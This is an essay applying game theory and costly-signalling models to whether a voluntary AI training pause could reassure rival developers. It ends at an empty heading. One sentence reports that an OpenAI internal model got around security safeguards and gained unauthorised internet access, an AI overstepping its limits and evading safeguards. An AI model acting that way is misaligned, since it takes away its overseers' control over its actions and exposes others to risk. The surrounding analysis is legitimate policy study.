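# Can a temporary development pause work as a credible signal between rival AI developers?

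## What a pause is and what it would have to tell a rival

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that it had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's rivals had to decide how to interpret the delay.

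A training pause is a temporary, voluntary stop to some or all training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Most debate about pauses is about whether the extra time would help researchers make the models less dangerous. But a pause may also work as a signal to rivals. Suppose that several developers would each prefer to go slower, but each keeps going because it expects the others to. If one of them pauses without any agreement, it might persuade the others that it would keep to a mutual slowdown, and they might then slow down too. But they might instead use the time to pull ahead.

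### What a developer can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. In the last three stages, they turn the model into a product, put it into use and keep it up to date.

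A developer could halt work at any of these points. Pretraining is the obvious one, since it is a single long, expensive run with a definite start, and it is the stage that Anthropic delayed. But stopping only pretraining is a partial pause, because a model can still improve a good deal without it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that developers under a limit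 on pretraining would get more out of reinforcement learning and spend the interval looking for better training methods. The same worry applies to a developer that limits only its own pretraining.

Before the final training run that produces a finished model, a company does many smaller runs as experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares three companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that final runs made up less than half of each company's research and development spending on computing power. If other developers resemble these, one that postpones its final run but continues its experiments is still using most of its research computing power.

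A broader pause would need a definition of what it covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would hold up even if companies relabelled their work to escape it. They note that the simplest such definition counts everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can keep using their computers for safety research. That seems right as policy, but it makes a pause less convincing as a signal, because a suspicious rival could doubt how each exemption is being used.

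A rival learns from a pause only to the extent that the developer would otherwise have been training. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Anthropic's announcement on the internet forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether the company had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would now turn to post-training anyway. If so, the company would have given up nothing by pausing.

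Holding back the release of a finished model is different from pausing development, although people easily confuse the two. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions the release, but the text describes delayed training. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally, including for research on the next one, so it loses sales but may lose no ground to its rivals.

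### The rivals

According to Epoch AI, the best-resourced frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Elon Musk's xAI now goes by SpaceXAI, the name used in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Tencent and ByteDance.

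ABC News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the usual gap between American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. A six-week pause amounts to nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models.

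### Three messages

A developer might pause to warn that it thinks the danger is real, to say that it values safety above winning, or to offer to hold back if its rival does. These messages are easy to confuse because a developer could mean all three at once, but a rival can fully believe the warning and still doubt the offer.

The reason is that someone who fears AI may conclude that the safest course is to build it before less careful people do. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, illustrated this with rough figures. In that example, a developer thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only about a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, because it would lower the chance from about 80% to about 60%. The figures are illustrative, but any developer that believes it is more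 careful than its competitors could reason this way, and presumably most developers believe that about themselves.

Amodei's essay announcing the delay shows how a rival could believe one of these messages and not another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief" in a set of principles for regulating AI, which is close to a pure warning. It also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives as one reason that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese developer could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still conclude that Anthropic intends to stay ahead.

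A developer offering a conditional pause says it will hold back if its rivals do and start again if they don't. Giving priority to safety doesn't convey that condition either. A developer that cared about safety above all might pause whatever its rivals did, and rivals who believed this would learn that they could race without much competition, which some would welcome. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, leans towards a conditional offer. It gives figures on the company's use of AI and computing power in research, and adds that the company would expect these to shift if developers coordinated on pace. That is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

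### Conditional cooperators and racers

In game theory, a player's "type" is what it really wants, as opposed to what it announces. Two types matter most for a training pause. A conditional cooperator would rather hold back than win the race, provided that its rivals also hold back. A racer would use a rival's restraint to pull ahead.

Rivals cannot observe a developer's type directly, and they can see little of the conduct that might reveal it. Anthropic says in introducing its September measurements that the world can't see what goes on inside AI labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that the public knows especially little about systems that companies use only in-house.

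A developer may also be a different type towards different rivals. Amodei wants industry and democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together. He also wants coordination with China on safety, while the United States keeps its export controls. These positions would be consistent with Anthropic being a conditional cooperator towards OpenAI but closer to a racer towards DeepSeek. A pause that reassured OpenAI might then do little to reassure DeepSeek.

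### Two games

Whether reassurance helps depends on what the developers want, as two simple games illustrate. In both, developers A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

If both are racers, they are playing the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects a lighter sentence for betraying the other.

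| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A should race either way, and by the same reasoning, so should B. They each get 2, when they could each have had 3 by both holding back.

If both developers are conditional cooperators, they are playing the assurance game. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if they stay together, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare. The table is the same except that the two best outcomes are swapped.

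| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching B. A prefers to hold back if B holds back (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). Both holding back is stable, but unfortunately both racing is stable too.

A's trust in B can be expressed as *p*, the probability A assigns to B holding back. If we treat the payoffs as amounts and not just rankings, holding back in the assurance game is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the values are 1 + 2*p* and 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, and A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

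The prisoner's dilemma result applies to a single play. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of renewed racing can make restraint worthwhile even for a racer, at least while enough rounds remain. A commenter on the Anthropic delay reasoned similarly, expecting the company not to fake a pause unless superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was only months away. Before then, the commenter argued, the company would be sacrificing trust for a very minor gain.

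The threshold of one half comes from the numbers in the table, and the real one could be much higher. If holding back alone would be a disaster for A, worth −7 instead of 1, then *p* has to exceed nine tenths. Having more rivals also makes restraint harder to justify. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if five other developers all hold back, and A thinks each of them is 90% likely to do so, independently of the rest. The chance that all five do is about 59%.

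Real developers also don't know which game they are in. A's estimate *p* can't be higher than the probability that B is a conditional cooperator, because a racer never holds back in a single play. It may well be lower, because a conditional cooperator that distrusts A will also race. Two developers who would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing because neither knows the other's preference, and this is the case where a pause could help most.

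### Signals and binding commitments

In both tables A gains when B holds back, whatever A itself intends to do. A racer therefore has good reason to claim to be a conditional cooperator, so the claim alone shows very little. Researchers look instead to costly signals, which are informative because a racer would lose too much by imitating them. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI companies as well as to governments. It warns that companies may weigh such losses differently from governments, or from firms in other countries, so the audience can misjudge how much a company gave up to send a signal.

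A signal leaves the sender free to change course, however much the sender gives up to send it. A binding commitment removes some of that freedom, and it can change the behavior of players whom no signal would persuade. A treaty with inspectors could, for example, impose a penalty worth 2 on anyone who races. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoff from racing would then fall from 4 to 2 if B holds back, and from 2 to 0 if B races. Holding back would give A 3 and 1 in those cases, so it would be the better choice whatever B does. Neither side would need to trust the other's motives, although both would need to trust the inspectors. A voluntary pause isn't binding. The developer can end it at any time, and it ends after a few weeks anyway, so its value as a signal depends on what it leads rivals to expect afterwards.

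### What would count as success

A pause works as a signal if it changes what rivals believe about the developer that paused, and that change in belief leads them to act differently. Either step can fail, and rivals can change their beliefs without changing their behavior. A racer may become quite sure that its competitor is sincere but keep racing, and feel more comfortable doing so. A conditional cooperator may raise its estimate that the competitor is sincere from 20% to 40%, but still carry on as before because it needed 50% to change course.

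Rivals may also slow down for reasons of their own. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This was about two months before Anthropic's announcement. If it had happened two months after, it might easily have been mistaken for a response. For a signal, a rival's restraint counts as reciprocation only if the rival adopts it in response to the first developer's pause, and dates alone cannot establish that.

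In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that developers rarely disclose, showing how his company's pretraining loss had fallen over the years. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve the following month and said he was "responding in kind". This is a small example of a clear answer, because the response and the reason for it are both on record. But the two companies were exchanging data, and neither had to train any less.

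## Models of costly signalling applied to a pause

A developer gives up little by publishing a curve, and a racer could do it as easily as anyone else. Pausing is a bigger sacrifice, but a sacrifice is informative only if it is greater for some developers than for others. Economists first worked out why by studying job seekers.

### Spence's job applicants

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. A poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but good workers find it easier. An amount *y* of education costs a poor worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

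Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to get any amount other than zero or *y\**. A poor worker earns 1 without studying and would be left with 2 − *y\** after studying, so doesn't study if *y\** is above 1. A good worker is left with 2 − *y\**/2 after studying, which is better than 1 if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates good workers from poor ones, and an employer who expected educated workers to be better will find that they are.

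Employers can use education to tell high-ability workers from low-ability ones only because it costs the two groups different amounts. Spence calls it a critical assumption that signalling costs fall as ability rises. If education cost both groups the same, they would get the same amount of it, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

The model also has an equilibrium for every requirement between 1 and 2, and which one a market settles into depends on what employers happen to believe. Employers can correct those beliefs through experience, because they hire one wave of applicants after another and see how they turn out. AI developers can't learn about pauses this way, because there are only a handful of them and they rarely pause. However, Spence restricted the model to people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier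 developers deal with each other constantly, so they could build one.

### How long a pause would have to be

Let *k* be what each week of a training pause costs a developer, counting lost ground, lost revenue and idle equipment. A pause of *t* weeks then costs *kt*. Let *B* be what the developer gains if its rivals come to believe that it is a conditional cooperator and slow down. Each type has its own *k* and its own *B*. The types separate if one length of pause meets both of these conditions:

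- *kt* ≤ *B* for the cooperator, so that it is willing to pause;
- *kt* ≥ *B* for the racer, so that it is not willing to imitate the pause.

Suppose each week of pausing lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and being believed raises it by 10. It will then pause for up to ten weeks. The table shows three possible racers. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Racer | Cost per week | Gain from being believed | Shortest pause that deters it | Pauses that separate |
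|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 12 | 4 weeks | 4 to 10 weeks |
| Has more to gain | 3 | 40 | 13.3 weeks | none |
| Short of computing power | 1 | 12 | 12 weeks | none |

The ordinary racer loses 3 for each week it pauses and gains 12 if its rival slows down, so a four-week pause is enough to deter it. If the rival's slowdown were worth 40 to the racer, perhaps because it could then win the race outright, deterring it would take more than 13 weeks, but the cooperator would pause for at most ten. The last racer loses only 1 a week by pausing, because it has too few chips to start its next big training run anyway. Deterring it would also take a longer pause than the cooperator would accept.

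In general, a pause can separate racers from cooperators only if the ratio of the racer's weekly cost to the cooperator's is at least as large as the ratio of their gains. The ordinary racer meets this condition, since its cost is 3 times the cooperator's and its gain only 1.2 times. The racer with more to gain does not, because its ratios are 3 for cost and 4 for gain, and neither does the racer short of chips, whose ratios are 1 and 1.2. In Spence's example, both groups of workers stood to receive the same higher wage, so a difference in cost was enough. But a developer that wants to exploit its rivals' restraint may well value that restraint more than a developer that only wants to match it.

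A six-week pause would distinguish the cooperator from the ordinary racer but not from the other two types, whose pauses would look the same to the rival. The rival therefore has to judge the pause by what it knows about the developer's finances, chips and prospects, as well as by its length.

The rival's expectations matter too, as the employer's did. Any pause length from four to ten weeks could serve as the dividing line between cooperators and racers. If the rival expected a serious developer to pause for at least eight weeks, a cooperator that paused for six would lose six weeks of development without convincing the rival, even though no ordinary racer would have paused that long.

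A pause is harder to use as a signal when the developer has competitors besides the one it wants to reassure. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states find it harder to signal good intentions than willingness to fight, partly because military restraint leaves even well-meaning states more exposed to third parties. An AI developer that pauses to reassure one rival likewise loses ground to all the others. Suppose this adds 2 a week to the cost of pausing for both types. The cooperator will then pause for at most 3.3 weeks, and 2.4 weeks are enough to deter the ordinary racer. Separation is still possible, but the range of suitable lengths shrinks from six weeks to less than one.

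### Can a racer always afford to wait?

The racer that gains 40 may be the realistic one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a state on course for a decisive advantage could not do this by accepting costs that are the same whatever it does later. Restrained and aggressive governments would both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it, because it could go on to dominate its adversaries. It would therefore accept whatever costs the restrained government accepted, and wait to act aggressively.

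A training pause differs from this case in that the developer gives up part of its lead. The state in Patell and Guest's argument can spend money on reassurance and still get its decisive advantage. Suppose a racer is 13 weeks ahead and its gain of 40 shrinks in proportion to the lead it gives up. After a seven-week pause, the gain would be about 18, and the pause itself would have cost 21. Pauses of seven to ten weeks would then separate the types again, although six weeks would be slightly too short. This doesn't help with a racer that is behind, since it has no lead to lose.

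Patell and Guest also point out that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is on track to get one. It would then need less reassurance. Likewise, a rival AI developer that expects the lead to change hands several times has less to fear from being deceived once.

### Why restraint might cost a racer more

So far we have assumed that a racer loses more than the other type from each week of a pause. The political scientist Andrew Kydd derived a difference of this kind from what the two types want. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the model further in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

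Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a numerical version in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A cooperator has the payoffs of an assurance game, and a racer has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 2 to a cooperator and 1 to a racer, while exploiting the other side is worth 1 to a cooperator and 2 to a racer. Both types get 0 if everyone races and −1 if they are exploited. When the other side holds back, doing the same therefore lowers only a racer's payoff.

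The two sides play two rounds, choosing at the same time in each. Every payoff in the first round is the corresponding payoff in the second multiplied by a number α, which is less than 1. Let *p* be each side's initial trust, the probability it gives to the other side being a cooperator. In a single round, a cooperator still needs *p* to be at least one half to cooperate, so the interesting case is when *p* is lower.

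Suppose that cooperators hold back in the first round and racers don't, and that cooperators hold back in the second round only if both sides did so in the first. We can then compare how well each type expects to do over the two rounds.

- A cooperator expects *p*(2α + 2) − (1 − *p*)α if it holds back in the first round and *p*α if it races. It prefers to hold back if α is at most 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*).
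- A racer expects 2*p*α if it races in the first round. If it pretends to be a cooperator and then races in the second, it expects *p*(α + 2) − (1 − *p*)α. It prefers to race openly if α is at least 2*p*.

Since 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*) is larger than 2*p* whenever *p* is between zero and one half, some value of α always meets both conditions. If *p* is 20%, the first round needs to matter between 0.4 and 0.67 times as much as the second. Racers sometimes hold back to deceive if the first round matters less than this, and holding back is too risky even for cooperators if it matters more. Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd as saying that states that really want security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

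This result is encouraging, but the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. At a *p* of 10%, it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25. Developers who badly distrusted each other would need to know quite precisely how much a first pause was worth compared with the restraint they hoped would follow. There is also an equilibrium at every level of trust in which everybody races in both rounds. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic, arguing that cooperators who trusted each other would not settle for it, but it seems harder to set aside among AI developers who are already racing. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found that people responded to the signals in the direction Kydd predicted, but less strongly.

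The timing also matters. In Kydd's game, a racer that holds back in the first round may miss a chance to exploit a partner who is also holding back. A developer that pauses alone knows that its rivals are still training, so it misses no such chance. With the payoffs above, pausing alone lowers either type's payoff by α. If the rival then holds back, the cooperator gets 2 by holding back too, and the racer gets 2 by exploiting it. Both types face the same loss and the same possible gain, so the pause does not separate them.

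A unilateral pause therefore works as a signal only if the types differ in some further way. The racer might suffer more from falling behind because it cares more about being first. Or the cooperator might value mutual restraint more than the racer values winning, which is possible if it thinks racing could end in catastrophe. Without one of these differences, the developers would do better to take a small step together. Charles Osgood's GRIT tries to reach joint restraint from a unilateral start, with one side announcing a series of small concessions and inviting the other to reciprocate.

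### What the rival has to believe

Even a good signal may not persuade a rival to hold back. Suppose that a rival gains 4 from mutual restraint, loses 6 if it holds back and the other developer exploits it, and gets 0 if it races. If *p* is now the chance that the other developer will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, which is better than racing only if *p* is above 60%.

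Suppose the rival starts out 30% confident that the developer is a cooperator, and expects 90% of cooperators and 20% of racers to pause in these circumstances. Out of 100 such developers, 27 of the 30 cooperators and 14 of the 70 racers would pause. So 27 of the 41 developers that paused would be cooperators, and the rival's confidence should rise to about 66%, which is enough.

If half of all racers would pause, the same calculation gives 27 cooperators among the 62 developers that pause, or about 44%. The pause makes the rival more confident that the developer is a cooperator, but the rival should still race.

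Bayes' rule gives a general test of whether a pause raises confidence enough. The odds that a developer is a cooperator after it pauses equal the odds before the pause multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a cooperator would pause divided by the probability that a racer would. Raising confidence from 30% (odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43) to 60% (odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5) requires a likelihood ratio of at least 3.5. The ratio was 4.5 in the successful case (90% over 20%) and 1.8 in the unsuccessful one.

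The required ratio depends heavily on where the rival starts.

| Confidence before the pause | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 60% | Most racers that can pause, if 90% of cooperators do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 7% |
| 20% | 6 | 15% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |

So the same pause might persuade a friendly competitor but have almost no effect on a hostile one. The effect also depends on how many cooperators would pause. If only 40% would, a rival that initially put the chance of facing a cooperator at 30% would have to believe that no more than about 11% of racers would pause too in order to be persuaded.

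Even 66% confidence that the pausing developer is a cooperator may not be enough, because cooperators sometimes race too. If the rival thinks cooperators hold back only 90% of the time, its confidence that the developer will hold back is about 59%, and it should race after all.

Rivals can also learn from the absence of a pause. Under the more favourable assumptions, three cooperators and 56 racers out of the 100 don't pause, so if a developer keeps training when rivals expected a pause, their confidence that it is a cooperator drops from 30% to about 5%. Once pausing has become a recognised signal, a cooperator that is unable to pause looks like a racer. Spence's workers can similarly be worse off when signalling is possible. If half of them were poor workers and nobody could signal, everyone would be paid the average of 1.5. With signalling, poor workers get 1, and good workers are also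 left with less than 1.5 after the cost of their education.

### Four ways to pay

The calculations so far have treated the cost of a pause as fixed, whatever the developer does next, but costs can also depend on later conduct. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that audiences at home would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, and under broad conditions they did not bluff with either kind of signal.

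Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two cases differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek called the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs. All four mechanisms have counterparts in a training pause.

| | Paid whatever the developer does later | Depends on what the developer does later |
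|---|---|---|
| **Paid at the outset** | *Sunk costs:* training time already given up | *Reducible costs:* a deposit that the developer gets back if it keeps its word |
| **Paid later** | *Installment costs:* the remaining weeks of an announced pause | *Tied hands:* a penalty for racing while rivals hold back |

On the day a developer announces a six-week pause, nearly all of the cost is still in the future, and it becomes a sunk cost only as the weeks go by. Quek makes the same point about military bases. When the United States announces a nuclear base abroad, it commits itself to a future cost, which it sinks only when it builds the base.

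Some installment costs are impossible to escape, for example because dismantling a base would cost more than maintaining it. The signaller can stop incurring others at any time. Quek observes that these avoidable costs create their own commitment problem and may need some form of tied hands to support them. A voluntary pause imposes avoidable costs, so a rival should give the announcement less weight than the planned length of the pause suggests, and watch whether the developer completes it.

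Reducible costs, which are less familiar, are incurred up front but partly offset if the sender carries out its threat. Quek's examples come from threats of war. A government pays for bomb shelters immediately, but recovers some of their value only if it fights, because they make the war less costly. According to Quek, the sender can prepay part of the cost of carrying out its threat, make the threat less costly to carry out, or arrange to gain politically at home if it follows through.

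A developer might prepay for restraint by buying the monitoring equipment that a mutual slowdown would need. It could make a slowdown cheaper by leasing its training chips to customers on long contracts, so that the chips earned money while it held back. A chief executive who argued publicly for slowing down would look foresighted if a mutual slowdown followed. In each case the developer has given up something that it recovers only by holding back, so its incentives shift towards restraint.

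A pause that isn't a credible signal on its own can become one if the developer also faces a penalty that depends on its later conduct. Suppose any developer that pauses must also promise not to race while its rivals are holding back, and incurs a penalty only if it breaks that promise. An eight-week pause costs the racer 24, less than the 40 it gains from being believed. A penalty of 16 reduces that gain to 24, which the cost of the pause cancels out, so the racer no longer benefits from deception. A cooperator that keeps its promise loses only 8, the cost of the pause. The racer could still pause and then keep the promise to avoid the penalty, but its rival would then have the restraint it wanted. With a penalty of 40 or more, the promise would be credible without a pause.

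It is hard to find someone who will impose the penalty. Fearon was writing about governments that want to look firm, whose voters may well punish a leader for backing down from a threat. Yoder argues that reassurance has few equivalents, since the public is less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint made to an adversary. An AI company has a similar problem with its investors and customers, who might welcome a return to training. Employees who joined because of the company's stance on safety might be better placed to impose the penalty, since they could leave.

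For this reason, Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, particularly escrow. A state would hand over assets and forfeit them if it broke its commitment, so the penalty would not depend on anyone's disapproval. They admit that the idea is largely untried and that the deposit might have to be enormous. AI companies could try it on a smaller scale by depositing money or computing time that they would lose if they resumed development early. But someone would have to decide whether a company had broken its commitment, so the scheme would still need trusted inspectors.

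*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) applies all four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models and votes in international bodies. It classes licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Installment costs cover continuing verification and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres, and reducible costs cover investment in models that are easier to interpret. The report's three case studies are military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and how companies develop and release language models.

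Most of these examples are promises to test, register or explain AI systems, and a developer could keep all of them while training as fast as before. They are perhaps most useful as additions to a pause. Chip accounting, for instance, would let a rival check that the developer's computers were idle, although CSET notes that such transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

CSET also warns that signals sent together can contradict each other. Anthropic's delay is a possible example, given what Amodei's essay said about authoritarian states. But CSET thinks companies and governments can make each other's commitments more credible when their messages agree, so a pause that a developer's government openly supported might be more credible than one it only tolerated.

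### When the developer has its own reasons to pause

A common objection is that a pause proves nothing if it was in the developer's interest anyway. The developer may have needed time to fix a security problem or wanted to impress regulators. On this view, a pause is a real signal only if it disadvantages the developer.

In Spence's model, a signal doesn't have to hurt the honest sender. A student "need not think of himself as signaling" and may simply be after a better salary. Spence adds in a note that education can bring other returns, such as status, which go into the same calculation. Yoder says directly that a state's signal must be costly to a dishonest sender to be credible, but may be costless to an honest one.

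It therefore matters whether a racer would have had the same reason to pause. In the earlier example, the cooperator and the ordinary racer separate when the pause lasts between four and ten weeks. We can extend that example by adding a private benefit worth 9 to the developer that pauses.

If only a cooperator gets the private benefit, perhaps because it values the extra time for safety research, it will pause for up to 19 weeks. The racer still gives up at four, and the signal is easier to send than before. If both types get the benefit, the racer will pause for up to seven weeks, so a six-week pause no longer separates them, but one of between seven and 19 weeks does. If only the racer gets it, the range shrinks to between seven and ten weeks. The objection is therefore too strong as it stands, because a private benefit weakens a pause of a given length only if racers receive it.

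But in practice, rivals often can't tell why the other side acted. Yoder compares this to an equation with two unknowns, since the observer has to work out both what the sender wants and which of its aims explains the act. China's push to control the South China Sea might reflect national identity, which matters little to the United States, or a wish to control shipping routes, which matters a great deal. A sender with something to hide will encourage whichever reading suits it, so a developer that paused for convenience would prefer to describe the pause as restraint.

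Even a small doubt of this sort can greatly weaken the signal. The rival in the example began at 30% confidence, and 90% of cooperators and 20% of racers would make the pause. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that an unrelated event, such as a late chip delivery, would have forced any developer to stop. Then 95% of cooperators and 60% of racers would pause, and the rival's confidence would rise only to about 40%. A chance of about 8% is enough to push the likelihood ratio below the required 3.5. The commenter who wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining raised a doubt of this kind, and a rival could remain unpersuaded without thinking it very likely.

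A developer can rule out some of these explanations by pausing when its chips are installed and the next run is ready to begin. It can also say beforehand what its rivals must do for the pause to continue. A company that was only waiting for chips would have no reason to extend its pause when a competitor joined in, so extending it would give rivals better evidence than the original six weeks did.

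## Models of gradual restraint and of technology races

A developer that extends its pause when a competitor joins in is already trading restraint in steps. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, set out the rules of GRIT ("graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction") in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), a book about the nuclear arms race. The main ones are:

- Announce each step in advance, as part of a policy of reducing tension.
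- Carry it out on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing.
- Invite an answer, but don't demand one.
- Keep the ability to retaliate.
- Take larger steps if the other side answers.

A developer following these rules might announce a two-week training pause, keep to it whatever its rivals said, and name some responses it would welcome. It would keep its chips and staff ready to resume, and offer a four-week pause next time if a rival responded.

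The rule about retaliation fits AI less well than the other rules do. A government that gave up some of its missiles could still destroy an attacker with the rest, so it could survive a mistake about the other side's intentions. A developer can retaliate only by resuming training, which doesn't bring back the weeks it lost by pausing.

### Tit-for-tat

GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

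With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a developer that races once against a tit-for-tat rival gets 4 instead of 3. The rival races in the next round, and the developer gets 1 instead of 3 if it holds back again. Racing is therefore the better choice only if the chance of another round is below one half.

If two developers each copy what the other does, a race that has already started will continue. GRIT can break this cycle because one side takes several steps toward restraint without waiting for a response. Both strategies work only if the race lasts long enough for responses to matter. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race as a series of development rounds in which safe work is slower. When the finish is near, developers that ignore safety come to dominate, and reciprocity makes little difference. When it is distant, reciprocity is enough to keep development safe, even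 if monitoring is poor.

### Starting small

Joel Watson showed in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) that partners who doubt each other can reach full cooperation if the stakes begin low enough and rise gradually. Untrustworthy partners tend to cheat early, when they can do little damage.

Suppose developer A plans pauses of one, two, four and eight weeks, and begins each longer pause only if its rival has matched the previous one.

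| Step | Length of A's pause | Weeks the rival has already matched | Lead the rival gains by not answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 0 | 1 week |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 1 | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 3 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 8 weeks | 7 | 8 weeks |

If A had paused for all 15 weeks at once, a racer could have gained 15 weeks on A. With the pause split into stages, the racer can gain at most eight weeks, and only after pausing for seven weeks itself.

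The drawback is that a racer can easily match a one-week pause. Suppose developer A is initially 30% confident that its rival is a cooperator. Suppose also that 90% of cooperators would answer at each step, but so would 80% of racers at the first step, 60% of the remaining racers at the second and 40% at the third. A's confidence would rise to about 33% after the first answer, 42% after the second and 62% after the third. Together, the three answers raise it above the 60% needed in the earlier example, which no single answer would have done, and A never risks more than four weeks.

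This depends on racers dropping out along the way, and a patient racer might stay in. It loses no ground to A by matching A's pauses, and the table shows that the reward for breaking off doubles each time. A racer that knew the plan would match the first three steps and exploit the fourth. A would do better to keep the later steps modest and announce no final one, so that a racer that breaks off always loses some future restraint from A. Osgood also wanted the timing and nature of each initiative to be hard to predict, which would make such planning harder.

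### Lengthening the gap between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, proposes a similar staircase for AI companies. Each company would agree to a minimum gap between its frontier releases. The gap would grow by about two weeks after each release until it reached a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks, and the companies could shorten it again if one defected. A company that releases a model every six weeks would release its next three after gaps of 8, 10 and 12 weeks, so the third would arrive in week 30 instead of week 18.

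According to the post, the scheme needs little inspection because anyone can see when a company releases a model. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily reduce training, so a company that is racing could keep training during each gap and release a bigger improvement at the end.

The post also suggests that Chinese companies might agree because they are some months behind, so a few more weeks would matter little to them. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but it would also make their compliance weak evidence of their intentions. A company could send a stronger signal by delaying its training runs by the same stages, though this would be much harder for rivals to check.

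### What a pause reveals about the lead

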